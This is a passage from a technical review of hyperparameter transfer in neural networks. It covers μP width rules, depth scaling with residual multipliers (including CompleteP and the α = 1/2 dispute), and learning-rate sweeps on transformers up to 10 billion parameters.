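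A loss curve is usually close to a parabola near its minimum, so the extra loss from transfer, c, is proportional to b², where b is the error in the transferred hyperparameter. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if c shrinks faster than the loss gap, a. If a and b both shrink as 1/√n, where n is the proxy's width, then c shrinks as 1/n. Making the proxy 16 times wider would then divide the loss gap by 4 and the extra loss from transfer by 16.

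They also proved that fast transfer is what makes tuning on a proxy more compute-efficient in the long run than tuning directly. Their formulas can be applied to the same rates, with training compute proportional to n² and one hyperparameter tuned by grid search. A thousandfold increase in compute then brings the final loss 4.6 times closer to the best possible value with direct tuning, and 5.6 times closer with transfer. With four hyperparameters, the factor drops to 3.2 for direct tuning but stays at 5.6 for transfer. If b shrinks only as fast as √a, the two strategies improve at the same rate.

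μP does not guarantee fast transfer. The table combines results from Ghosh and colleagues with proofs by Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*. Their network is like Hayou's but has only one trained matrix.

| Setting | Loss gap a | Hyperparameter gap b | Transfer cost c | Fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random hidden layer, tuned penalty on large weights (Ghosh and colleagues, proof) | 1/n | at most 1/n | at most 1/n² | Yes |
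| Linear network, fixed number of steps (Sakai and Imaizumi, proof) | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | Yes |
| Same network, special dataset, T steps (Sakai and Imaizumi, proof) | 1/n^T | 1/√n | 1/n^T | No |
| Two-layer nonlinear network with Adam (Ghosh and colleagues, experiment) | a | about √a | about a | No |

In the special dataset, the inputs all have the same length and are orthogonal. An infinitely wide network can fit such data perfectly in one step, so all the loss at finite width comes from the random deviations that also shift the best learning rate. Transfer still works in the ordinary sense, since every gap goes to zero as width grows, but it has no speed advantage.

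The nonlinear network in the last row was trained to classify whether a point in 64 dimensions lies outside a ball. Its best learning rate under μP kept rising gradually with width. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the task is the cause, because a two-layer network needs a very large number of units to represent a ball accurately, and networks of realistic width may be far from the infinite-width limit. Their estimate comes from a curve fitted to a limited range of widths, so it is weaker evidence than a proof. In another of their tests, the best learning rate for Adam shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the best rate for narrower networks was clearly worse beyond that width.

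The theory also doesn't establish how well hyperparameters transfer in long training runs. Sakai and Imaizumi proved that transfer stays fast if the number of steps T grows more slowly than √n, where n is the width, and the proxy and target train for the same number of steps. In their result, the ratio of the loss added by transfer to the loss gap is proportional to T/√n. At a width of 4,096, √n is 64, whereas *Tensor Programs V* gives a million steps for a full training run of BERT-large, an early language model. The proof shows that slow growth in T is sufficient, not that it is necessary, so hyperparameters may also transfer well in longer runs. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer* warns that corrections too small to matter in a few steps can accumulate over a long run and shift the best learning rate.

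None of these proofs covers Adam or weight decay. Omitting weight decay could matter a lot, because Zhou and colleagues cite findings that μTransfer works mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the decay.

### What might make the learning rate settle early

One candidate explanation is the curvature of the loss. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and it equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is quadratic with sharpness λ, gradient descent diverges when the learning rate η exceeds 2/λ. So if sharpness does not depend on width, the upper limit on the learning rate would be the same at every width.

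Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, found that sharpness behaves this way under μP. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used a network of width 4,096 to approximate infinite width. During training, the narrower networks' losses moved away from the wide network's loss, while their sharpness moved closer to its sharpness. Under the neural tangent parametrization, sharpness fell as width increased, and the learning rate did not transfer. They reproduced some of these results with larger image models and GPT-2.

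The link between matching sharpness and learning-rate transfer is a correlation, and training itself may produce it. Sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so networks trained at the same learning rate could end up equally sharp even if their best learning rates differ. Noci and colleagues partly address this concern with networks of different depths, whose sharpness matched while staying below 2/η and whose learning rate still transferred.

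The largest stable learning rate need not be the best one. In Sakai and Imaizumi's linear network, the stability limit is 2m/λ₁, where m is the number of training examples and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the data. As training gets longer, the best constant rate approaches 2m/(λ₁ + λᵣ), where λᵣ is the matrix's smallest positive eigenvalue. In their example, m = 4, λ₁ = 7 and λᵣ = 1, so the best rate is 1 and the limit is about 1.14. Raising λᵣ to 1.5 would lower the best rate to about 0.94 without changing the limit. The smallest positive eigenvalue matters because the error shrinks slowly in the direction where the loss is flattest.

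Ghosh and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the whole course of training. After smoothing out oscillations in the weights, they approximated the loss reduction at each step by multiplying the gradient by the weight update. For each matrix, they then split this reduction into directions and ranked them by size. They conjecture that the leading directions behave almost identically at every width and determine the best learning rate, and that the remaining directions provide the benefit of extra width but hardly affect that rate.

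The results for the Llama-style transformers fit this account. The top 60 directions produced most of the loss reduction, and the amount they produced was nearly the same at each width. The remaining directions contributed more as width grew, especially late in training, but their contribution changed little when the learning rate varied near its optimum. Ghosh and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative, because accurately measuring how fast each part converges would take too much compute.

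They found a similar division among individual CIFAR-10 images. For the quarter of images that a small network learned mostly through its leading directions, the best learning rate was almost the same at every width. For the 5% that depended most on the other directions, the best learning rate fell noticeably as width increased.

Experiments with Muon, an optimizer that makes each update about equally strong in all its directions, give the conjecture mixed support. Only about ten leading directions matched across widths and, as the conjecture would predict, the learning rate tuned at width 128 was no longer the best for wide networks. Ghosh and colleagues then used a related optimizer, Dion, to limit how many directions are equalized. Transfer improved greatly, but the split between leading and remaining directions looked much as it had under Muon.

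Sakai and Imaizumi's proofs show that concentration in a few directions can't fully explain fast transfer. In their network every update acts along a single direction, both when transfer is fast and when the special dataset makes it slow. The two cases differ in how the loss curve responds to the random deviations of a finite network. Transfer is fast when those deviations raise or lower the curve by much more than the loss they add by shifting its lowest point.

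## Extending the rules to depth

μP's width rules control sums over the units of one layer. A deep network also adds up the contributions of its layers, and no width rule covers that sum. A base learning rate tuned on a network with 2 layers can therefore be wrong for one with 32, even if both have the same width.

Transformers and most deep image classifiers add up their layers through residual connections. A layer with a residual connection keeps the list of numbers it receives and adds a correction to it:

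h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + L^(−α) · F(h(ℓ)).

Here h(ℓ) is the running sum that reaches layer ℓ, F is the residual block that computes the correction, and L is the number of layers. The factor L^(−α) is the residual branch multiplier, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks with depth. An ordinary transformer has no multiplier, so α = 0. Each of its layers has an attention block and a feed-forward block, but counting one block per layer changes only the constants.

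### What the exponent does to the sum

The derivation again depends on the difference between random and correlated sums. Before training, the blocks' outputs form a random sum, which grows like √L if each output has size about one. The multiplier changes this growth to L^(1/2−α). With α = 1/2, the sum stays the same size at any depth. With α = 1 it shrinks like 1/√L, and with α below 1/2 it grows without limit as L increases.

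The running sum grows much faster in networks without normalization layers, because each block's output is then proportional to the sum it receives. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates this growth for blocks with one weight matrix and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer multiplies the running sum's mean square by 1 + (σ²/2)·L^(−2α), where σ² is the initial weight variance times the width. With σ² = 2 and no multiplier, 32 layers multiply the mean square by about four billion. With α = 1/2 they multiply it by about 2.7, and with α = 1 they increase it by only 3%.

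Training makes the blocks' contributions correlated. The gradient travels back along the same running sum, so neighboring layers receive nearly the same gradient and their updates change the sum in similar directions. If one step changes each block's output by δ, the L changes add up to about L · L^(−α) · δ. To keep this total at order one, δ must be proportional to L^(α−1). Under Adam, the learning rate sets the size of the step, so the hidden weights' learning rate must also be proportional to L^(α−1).

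The hidden learning rate therefore falls as 1/√L when α = 1/2 and doesn't depend on depth when α = 1. Values above 1 would require each block's output to grow with depth, so the useful range of α runs from 1/2 to 1.

### Converting settings from 2 layers to 32

Like the width rules, the depth rules use a ratio, the target's depth divided by a base depth at which all the parametrizations coincide. Suppose a 2-layer proxy and a 32-layer target both have width 256, and a sweep on the proxy gives a best Adam learning rate of 0.004. With a base depth of 2, the depth ratio is 16.

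The last two rows of the table show how the settings affect the running sum. They assume that the token's embedding and each block's initial output have size one, and that one step at a rate of 0.004 changes each block's output by 0.1, always in the same direction.

| | Proxy, 2 layers | 32 layers, μP only | 32 layers, α = 1/2 | 32 layers, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual branch multiplier | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
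| Adam rate, hidden weights | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Adam rate, embeddings and output weights | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Initial size of the running sum | 1.7 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Change after one step | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under μP alone, one step changes the deep network's running sum 16 times as much as the proxy's. Most transformers normalize the final sum before computing the output, which offsets part of this increase because the deep network's initial sum is also larger. Even so, the change is 56% of the initial sum in the target, compared with 12% in the proxy. Both depth rules bring the change back to 0.2. The α = 1/2 rule does this with a smaller multiplier and a lower learning rate, while the α = 1 rule uses only a smaller multiplier.

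The learning rates of the biases and normalization gains inside the blocks need the same depth correction as those of the hidden weights. Dey and colleagues found this when they ran a coordinate check on the α = 1/2 rule from earlier papers and saw that activations still grew with depth. Correcting those two rates made the activations stable. Adam's small constant ε should also shrink in proportion to the multiplier, because the gradients inside the blocks do. Weight decay needs no depth correction in their derivation.

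### The first depth rules

The 1/√L multiplier came first. In *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks (a standard design for images) on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes over the data. Under μP alone, the best learning rate transferred across widths but not depths. Multiplying each block's output by 1/√L made it transfer across both. They trained with SGD, whose learning rate needs no depth correction here because the gradient for a block's weights already contains a factor of 1/√L. The output multiplier scales the update's effect by 1/√L again, so each layer's effect is of order 1/L.

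Normalization layers partly fixed the problem without the multiplier, although transfer was more consistent with it. In all of Bordelon and colleagues' tests on image transformers trained with Adam, the learning rate transferred with or without the multiplier. A transformer's learning rate can therefore appear to transfer across moderate depths without a depth rule. But ordinary transformers stopped improving as layers were added, while those with the multiplier improved more steadily.

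Zheng and colleagues saw the same thing in GPT-2-style language models trained with a version of the Muon optimizer. Without a depth rule, the best learning rate barely changed across the depths they tried. When they removed the normalization layers, training became unstable and the learning rate no longer transferred. They conclude that normalization had hidden the problem, which would appear in deeper models.

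The theory behind the 1/√L multiplier takes both width and depth to infinity. A layer's position, ℓ/L, then acts like time running from 0 to 1. Bordelon and colleagues showed that the running sum follows a random path, with Brownian motion (the jitter of a particle in a fluid) from the initial weights and a steady drift from training. Features still change by order one in this limit, so it is not lazy. In their experiments, wide networks approached a stand-in for the limit at a rate of about 1/L, but in narrow networks the width was the bottleneck and extra depth didn't help.

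*Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Depth-μP, which also uses a multiplier of 1/√L. According to Dey and colleagues, that paper argued that no value of α gives true hyperparameter transfer, but that 1/2 works best in practice. Its reason was feature diversity, meaning how much representations differ across depths. With α = 1/2, the random contributions of the initial weights survive at any depth, so the running sum keeps changing randomly from layer to layer. With a larger α, these contributions vanish as depth grows, and the running sum follows a smooth curve.

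The theory in both papers assumes residual blocks with a single layer of weights. Bordelon and colleagues went beyond this theory in their experiments, testing networks with two convolutions per block and image transformers. Transformer blocks always contain more than one weight matrix. A feed-forward block has two, with a nonlinear function between them.

### CompleteP

Dey and colleagues call the rule with α = 1 CompleteP. They compared it with SP, μP and a corrected version of the α = 1/2 rule in language models of width 256 with 2 to 128 layers (the largest Llama 3 model has 126). They trained each model on 300 million tokens without weight decay.

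The best base learning rate was stable from 2 layers to 128 only with α = 1. With that setting, the best initialization scale was also stable, and deeper models reached lower losses without retuning. With α = 1/2, the best base learning rate rose with depth. At CompleteP's best rate, 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004), deeper models with α = 1/2 did not reliably beat shallower ones. They began to do so at 2⁻⁶, a rate four times as high.

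Runs of 300 million tokens are short for the larger of these models. Dey and colleagues repeated the test at 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most compute-efficient length, with tuned weight decay and larger batches for larger models. The loss then depended much less on the base learning rate. CompleteP still reached the lowest losses at the rate tuned on 2 layers, but the flatter loss curves make it harder to identify the best rate.

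The main comparison used models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embedding tables, again at 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the best combination of width and depth and the deepest model. Compute saved is measured relative to μP, so a negative number means the model needs more compute than μP to reach the same loss. Accuracy is an average over standard tests of common sense, knowledge and reading.

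| | μP | α = 1/2 | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **32 layers, width 1,984** | | | |
| Loss | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Compute saved | | −19.6% | 11.8% |
| Accuracy | 54.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| **179 layers, width 832** | | | |
| Loss | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Compute saved | | −23.7% | 34.4% |
| Accuracy | 52.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

Small differences in loss correspond to large savings in compute because loss falls slowly as compute increases. CompleteP's loss is 0.7% below μP's at 32 layers and 2.3% below it at 179, and by these figures doubling the compute lowers loss by only about 4%. Dey and colleagues converted loss into compute using a scaling law fitted to three points, one for each model size they trained. They used the law only between those points, which is safer than extrapolating.

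The comparison also uses hyperparameters transferred from 2 layers, and nobody retuned μP at 32 or 179 layers. Dey and colleagues attribute μP's disadvantage to hyperparameters that become less suitable as depth grows, so an engineer who can retune μP at full depth should expect a smaller saving than 11.8% or 34.4%. Those figures are relevant to engineers who can't retune at that depth.

CompleteP kept its advantage in longer training. When trained on 200 tokens per parameter, models with about 300 million non-embedding parameters and 125 layers reached a loss of 2.497 with CompleteP, 2.534 with α = 1/2 and 2.537 with μP. At 24 layers, the best depth for that size, CompleteP's loss was only 0.008 lower than μP's.

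These results also affect the choice of a model's shape. Language models often have a width about 100 times their depth, following experiments from 2020 that used SP. Those experiments put deep models at a disadvantage because the hyperparameters suited them less well than shallow ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, both μP and CompleteP did best at a width-to-depth ratio of about 62, but CompleteP stayed within 1% of the best loss down to a ratio of 12, compared with 39 for μP. Narrow, deep models are useful on hardware with little memory, which can load one layer at a time.

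### Why two matrices in a block make a difference

Dey and colleagues explain CompleteP's advantage by looking at what happens when training changes both matrices in a block. Their simplest example has width one, so the block multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If training changes these weights by d₁ and d₂, the block's product changes by

w₂d₁ + w₁d₂ + d₁d₂.

The first two terms are the linear part, the sum of the effects of changing each weight while the other stays fixed. The last term is the joint effect of changing both. Under the rules above, d₁ and d₂ are proportional to L^(α−1), so the ratio of the joint effect to the linear part is too. This ratio shrinks as 1/√L when α = 1/2 and doesn't shrink when α = 1.

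Suppose, for example, that w₁ and w₂ both start at 1 and that training doubles them in the 2-layer proxy. Their product rises from 1 to 4, and the joint effect accounts for a third of that increase of 3. In a 32-layer target with α = 1, the weights also double, so the joint effect is still a third of the change. With α = 1/2, the learning rate is a quarter as high, so each weight rises only to 1.25 and the joint effect is a ninth of the change. At 128 layers, it would be a seventeenth.

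A block whose joint effects vanish in this way is what Dey and colleagues call lazy. As width and depth grow, its response to an update approaches that of its linear approximation. This is narrower than lazy learning in a whole network. With α = 1/2, the network's representations still change by order one during training, but each block behaves as though its output were linear in its own weights. Complete feature learning requires that neither the output nor any layer become lazy with respect to any set of weights. Among values of α from 1/2 to 1, only α = 1 meets this requirement, which gives CompleteP its name.

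Multiplying an input by one matrix is linear in that matrix at any depth and for any α, so blocks with a single matrix have no joint effect to lose. This explains how α = 1/2 could look right in a theory based on one-layer blocks but be wrong for transformers.

Dey and colleagues reason that the best learning rate for a shallow network depends on both the linear and the joint effects, so it need not be best for a deep network in which the joint effects have faded. They call this argument a heuristic, and it gives a reason to expect drift without proving that there will be any. It fits the direction of the drift they found, since a higher base rate would restore some of the lost joint effect.

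### The spectral condition for width and depth

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by extending the spectral condition. For width alone, the condition requires every weight matrix and every update to have a norm of order one. With depth, they also require each block's contribution to the change in the running sum to be of order 1/L, so that the contributions from all L blocks add up to order one.

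Consider a block with two matrices, whose norms are w₁ and w₂. Let d₁ and d₂ be the norms of their updates and a the residual branch multiplier. Zheng and colleagues require every way of changing the block to contribute as much as it can without making training unstable, which gives three conditions, up to constant factors:

- a · w₂ · d₁ = 1/L
- a · w₁ · d₂ = 1/L
- a · d₁ · d₂ = 1/L

Multiplying the first two conditions and dividing by the third gives a · w₁ · w₂ = 1/L. The width rules set w₁ and w₂ to order one, so the multiplier a must be of order 1/L, as in CompleteP. Blocks with three or more matrices produce more conditions, but these don't change this result.

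The third condition does not apply to a block with one matrix. The multiplier then only has to keep the initial sum from growing, so it can be anything up to 1/√L. Both 1/√L and 1/L are acceptable, and choosing between them requires another criterion, such as feature diversity.

The result depends on the third condition, which comes from the principle that updates should be as large as possible. The network is still stable with α = 1/2, so someone who saw no need to maximize the joint effect could use that value. The derivation covers a single training step of a linear network, though Zheng and colleagues extend it, under further assumptions, to nonlinear networks and a fixed number of steps.

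The condition makes CompleteP easy to add to an existing implementation of μP. The engineer keeps the width rules for learning rates and multiplies each block's output by the base depth divided by the actual depth. Adam and most other modern optimizers need no further correction because they normalize the gradient, which removes the multiplier's effect on the size of the update. SGD doesn't normalize the gradient, so its learning rate needs a separate correction.

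### The dispute over α = 1/2

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) at Apple got a different result in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, which adapts CompleteP as part of a broader study that also covers batch size and training length. The best learning rate transferred across depth with both α = 1/2 and α = 1. For their largest model, α = 1/2 gave a slightly lower loss, which they suggest may be a benefit of feature diversity. They say their rules allow transfer for all values of α from 1/2 to 1, but they tested only the two endpoints.

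Zheng and colleagues later compared the same two exponents and reached the same conclusion as Dey and colleagues. The best learning rate changed with depth under α = 1/2 but stayed nearly fixed under α = 1. When they added a third matrix to every block, the best rate under α = 1/2 again rose clearly with depth.

| | Dey and colleagues | Mlodozeniec and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
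| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW | Muon, Shampoo and Sophia |
| Training text | SlimPajama | RedPajama | OpenWebText |
| Learning-rate decay | Linear, to zero | Cosine | Cosine |
| Best rate with α = 1/2 | Rises with depth | Transfers | Shifts with depth |
| Best rate with α = 1 | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers, with small shifts |

Apple's models, unlike those in the other AdamW study, normalize the queries and keys in each attention head, which makes training more stable. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mlodozeniec and colleagues also trained models without the normalization and still found no breakdown with α = 1/2.

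They point to the handling of Adam's ε as another possible cause. The original CompleteP paper gave the wrong scaling of ε for the embeddings, and its public code used one value of ε for all weights, contrary to the paper's advice. In Apple's implementation, the wrong scaling alone made a thorough coordinate check fail. Dey and colleagues have since acknowledged the mistakes and corrected the paper and the code.

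But ε seems unlikely to explain the drift. Dey and colleagues used 10⁻¹⁶ and report that a small enough value gives consistent training across width and depth whether or not it is scaled. When ε is that far below the typical gradient, changing it by a factor of about eight should have almost no effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't claim that ε explains the disagreement. Rerunning the original sweep with the corrected code would settle the question.

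The length of training may matter more. The drift was clearest in Dey and colleagues' runs of 300 million tokens, the same number that Zheng and colleagues used. When Dey and colleagues trained for longer, with tuned weight decay, the loss curves flattened, which makes a modest shift in the best learning rate easy to miss and means it has little effect on the loss. The range of depths also matters. With α = 1/2, going from 2 layers to 128 reduces the relative size of the joint effect eightfold. A fourfold increase in depth only halves it, which might not move the best learning rate enough to show up on a coarse grid.

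Zheng and colleagues trained the matrices inside the blocks with Muon, Shampoo and Sophia rather than AdamW, so their results don't show which of the two AdamW studies is right. The drift with α = 1/2 appeared with all three optimizers, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one. But all three rescale gradients in more elaborate ways than Adam does, so the best learning rate could still behave differently under AdamW.

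On this evidence, α = 1 is the safer choice, since the learning rate transferred with it in all three studies, but it may not be the best choice for every model. Zheng and colleagues found that with Sophia, SP reached a lower loss than CompleteP when they tuned each model separately. They also stress that their theory guarantees neither exact transfer at finite size nor the lowest possible loss. Values between 1/2 and 1 remain largely untested in these studies, but the theory predicts that the joint effect fades as L^(α−1). A 16-fold increase in depth would therefore halve the effect at α = 3/4 and reduce it to a quarter at α = 1/2.

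## Learning-rate sweeps across width: where transfer holds and where it breaks

The proofs cover only simple networks, so experiments are needed to show whether a learning rate carries over in a realistic transformer. The direct test is to sweep the base learning rate under μP at several widths and see whether the same value is best at each. The largest tests of 2022 used a method that needs less compute, copying settings from a small model to a large one and comparing the result with a published baseline.

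### The benchmark tests of 2022

*Tensor Programs V* tuned hyperparameters for BERT-large (350 million parameters) on a proxy with 13 million parameters. The random search covered 256 combinations of six hyperparameters, including a separate learning rate for the embeddings, and the proxy was trained for 100,000 steps with each. The search used about as much compute as one full training run of BERT-large. With the best settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the default settings of the Megatron codebase. The same settings lowered the loss of the smaller BERT-base from 1.995 to 1.970. When settings were copied under the standard parametrization instead, both models diverged.

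The larger test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which has a width of 4,096. Its proxy had the same depth but a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters. The team trained the proxy 467 times, on 4 or 16 billion tokens each time, and about a fifth of the runs diverged. The runs used about 3.3 trillion tokens in total, 11 times as many as the target's 300 billion. But each token took 1/168 as much compute in the proxy, so the search used only about 7% as much compute as training the target. The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun of GPT-3 with its original hyperparameters.

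The two GPT-3 runs differed in more than their hyperparameters, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap:

- **Number format.** The tuned model kept diverging with 16-bit numbers because some gradients became too small for the format to represent, so the team trained it with 32-bit numbers. The rerun used 16-bit numbers.
- **Attention.** The tuned model encoded the positions of tokens relative to one another. The rerun encoded absolute positions, a mistake that the team noticed only after finishing the experiments.
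- **Schedule.** The learning rate fell linearly in the tuned model, while the original GPT-3 recipe used a cosine curve.

Even a clean win over a baseline would not show that the best learning rate had transferred. The team would also have had to train the 6.7-billion-parameter model at lower and higher rates, but it used only one set of hyperparameters. A model can beat a baseline with a learning rate far from its best. In Lingle's 2024 experiments, for instance, a transformer of width 2,048 reached a loss of 2.574 under SP at its best rate. Under μP, the same size of model had a loss below 2.57 at all three tested rates from 2⁻⁸ to 2⁻⁴, so a copied rate could have been wrong by a factor of four in either direction and still have beaten SP.

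A smaller experiment in *Tensor Programs V* compares transfer with direct tuning of the same model. The target was a German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters, and the proxy was a quarter as wide. The team repeated the search 25 times and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. The same compute budget allowed 64 runs of the proxy or 5 of the target. The median score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The gap was larger at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62.

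When both methods tried the same number of settings, regardless of compute, direct tuning did slightly better, but its advantage seemed to vanish as the number of settings grew. So the proxy's best settings were close to the target's, at least over a fourfold change in width.

### Sweeps up to 1.2 billion parameters

Lingle tested learning-rate transfer directly by repeating the SP sweep described earlier with μP instead, keeping the same 24-layer transformers, widths, data and fourfold steps between rates. The base width was 128, so μP left the learning rates of the narrowest model unchanged. The entries are validation losses.

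| Base learning rate | Width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 3.846 | 3.114 | 2.711 |
| 2⁻⁸ | 3.743 | 2.993 | 2.553 |
| 2⁻⁶ | 3.695 | 2.953 | 2.511 |
| 2⁻⁴ | 3.884 | 3.221 | 2.563 |
| 2⁻² | 4.143 | 3.506 | 3.244 |

Under μP, the best learning rate is 2⁻⁶ at every width, and wider models do better at every rate. Under standard parametrization (SP), copying 2⁻⁶ from width 128 to width 2,048 gave a loss of 7.247.

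Lingle also repeated the SP sweep with twofold steps and a wider range of rates. The best SP rate was 2⁻⁶ at width 128, 2⁻⁷ at width 512 and 2⁻¹² at width 2,048. This irregular pattern makes it hard to extrapolate the best rate from small widths instead of changing the parametrization. Based on the first two widths, the best rate would halve each time the width quadruples, giving 2⁻⁸ at width 2,048. The loss at that rate was 2.902, compared with 2.574 at the best rate.

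The lowest μP loss at width 2,048 is 0.063 below the lowest SP loss, but the scaling rules do not account for the whole difference. The SP models also had biases, trainable normalization gains and a different attention scale, and some of these were harmful.

### Changes that break transfer

Lingle then altered the μP transformer one feature at a time and repeated the sweep. The best rate stayed at 2⁻⁶ with biases, query weights initialized to zero, a cosine learning-rate schedule, normalized embeddings, and multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values. Transfer also worked with SwiGLU and squared ReLU, two nonlinear functions that multiply activations together, although *Tensor Programs V* had warned that functions growing faster than their inputs can produce extreme values and slow the approach to infinite-width behavior.

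Five other changes moved the best learning rate. The last two columns show the loss at width 2,048 with the best rate copied from width 128, and the lowest loss in the sweep.

| Change to the μP transformer | Best rate, width 128 | Best rate, width 512 | Best rate, width 2048 | Loss with copied rate | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 2.511 | 2.511 |
| Trainable gain for each unit | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁸ | 2.605 | 2.553 |
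| One trainable gain per normalization layer | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁶ | 2.542 | 2.525 |
| Attention scale 1/√D instead of 1/D | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 2.555 | 2.525 |
| Standard weight decay, λ = 0.1 | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 2.535 | 2.502 |
| Lion optimizer | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁸ | 2.519 | 2.511 |

Trainable gains disrupted learning-rate transfer the most. When Lingle retrained the proxy model with three random seeds, its best learning rate was still 2⁻⁴, so the failure was not a fluke of one run. There is little reason to keep the gains, since the model at width 2,048 reached a lower loss without them.

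The scaling rules can't explain the failure with the 1/√D attention scale. Lingle fixed the head size D at 128, so using 1/√D instead of 1/D only makes the attention scores about 11 times larger at every width. The cause seems to be numerical precision, because the models stored their activations and gradients in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. When Lingle switched the proxy to 32-bit numbers and averaged three seeds, its best learning rate returned to 2⁻⁶. Averaging seeds without changing the format did not help.

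Because standard weight decay depends on the learning rate, Lingle also tested independent weight decay at three strengths. At every width, the best combination was a learning rate of 2⁻⁶ with λ = 10⁻⁴, which gave a loss of 2.498 at width 2,048, lower than anything in the table. However, the learning rate did not transfer at every strength. With λ = 10⁻³, the proxy did best at 2⁻⁴, but at width 512 that rate gave a loss of 3.312, compared with 2.997 at 2⁻⁶. An engineer who uses independent decay should tune it together with the learning rate.

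The failure with Lion, an optimizer that moves every weight by the same amount at each step, was probably due to chance. In the original sweep, the proxy's loss at a learning rate of 2⁻⁸ was 3.736, which made 2⁻¹⁰ look better. With three new seeds, the loss at 2⁻⁸ averaged 3.693, making it the proxy's best rate, as it was for the wider models. Even copying 2⁻¹⁰ from the proxy would have raised the loss by only 0.008.

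Some transfer failures occur because the proxy behaves too differently from its target. *Tensor Programs V* found that the best attention multiplier did not transfer when the narrowest model had heads of size 8, but did when heads had a size of at least 128. The paper suggests keeping the proxy's heads no smaller than 32 even if everything else shrinks. It also found that μP networks approach their infinite-width behavior more slowly with tanh, which limits activations to a fixed range. Activations fluctuate more in a narrow network, so tanh pushes more of them toward the ends of that range, making gradients smaller than in the target.

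### Why the 2022 sweeps looked cleaner

The earlier learning-rate sweeps in *Tensor Programs V* showed fewer problems. They used two-layer transformers trained for 10,000 steps on WikiText-2, a dataset of about two million words, usually at a constant learning rate. At the batch size used, this amounts to roughly 25 passes over the data. Large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, and their learning rate usually falls during training.

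Blake and colleagues trained models in two setups. In a setup like that of 2022, the learning rate transferred well across width. With a standard recipe for Llama-style models, the best rate drifted as width grew. They attribute the difference mainly to the older setup's constant learning rate and many passes over the data. Models trained that way overfitted so badly that their validation loss was unusable, and their training loss made transfer look better than it is in normal language-model training.

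Blake and colleagues restored transfer in the Llama-style setup by removing the trainable gains from the normalization layers, as Lingle had suggested, and replacing standard weight decay with independent weight decay. In a later sweep with their variant of μP, the best learning rate for width 256 was also close to the best for width 4,096.

Lingle found that the learning rate transferred across widths in a basic μP model that had neither trainable gains nor standard weight decay. It did not transfer in models that had either one, and most language models do. Blake and colleagues cite Lingle as showing that μP fails when applied directly to a language model, which is true of those models but not of the basic one. By both accounts, an engineer can't add μP to an ordinary Llama recipe and expect the learning rate to transfer.

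The criticism applies to the small sweeps of 2022 but not to the GPT-3 test, which used 300 billion tokens and a falling learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* itself reported that hyperparameters generally transfer if the proxy has a width of at least about 256, but that the best values can still shift slightly as models grow, usually with little effect on the loss.

### Drift between 2 million and 10 billion parameters

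Lingle's largest experiment measured such a shift. It used 12-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 8,192, giving models with 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Each model was trained on about 190 billion tokens with standard weight decay. On a grid of learning rates spaced a factor of four apart, 2⁻⁶ was best at every size. Lingle then tested rates between the grid points.

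| Base learning rate | 2M | 40M | 600M | 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ | 3.791 | 3.016 | 2.513 | 2.238 |
| 2⁻⁷ | 3.768 | 2.996 | 2.477 | 2.190 |
| 2⁻⁶ | 3.766 | 2.983 | 2.459 | 2.167 |
| 2⁻⁵ | 3.773 | 2.985 | 2.456 | 2.161 |
| 2⁻⁴ | 3.814 | 3.004 | 2.466 | 2.169 |

The tested learning rates are a factor of two apart, and the best is 2⁻⁶ for the two smaller models and 2⁻⁵ for the two larger ones. Fitting a parabola through each minimum and its neighbors puts the best rates near 2⁻⁶·³, 2⁻⁵·⁶, 2⁻⁵·³ and 2⁻⁵·¹. These estimates rise by a little more than a factor of two over a 64-fold increase in width. The rise slows as the models get wider, as one would expect if the best rate were approaching a limit. Each entry is a single run, so the decimals are rough.

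The 10-billion-parameter column shows no sudden jump in the best learning rate, which would have been more worrying than slow drift. Lingle had considered that a jump might occur because some earlier language models developed a few extremely large activations at around 7 billion parameters, which could affect the best learning rate.

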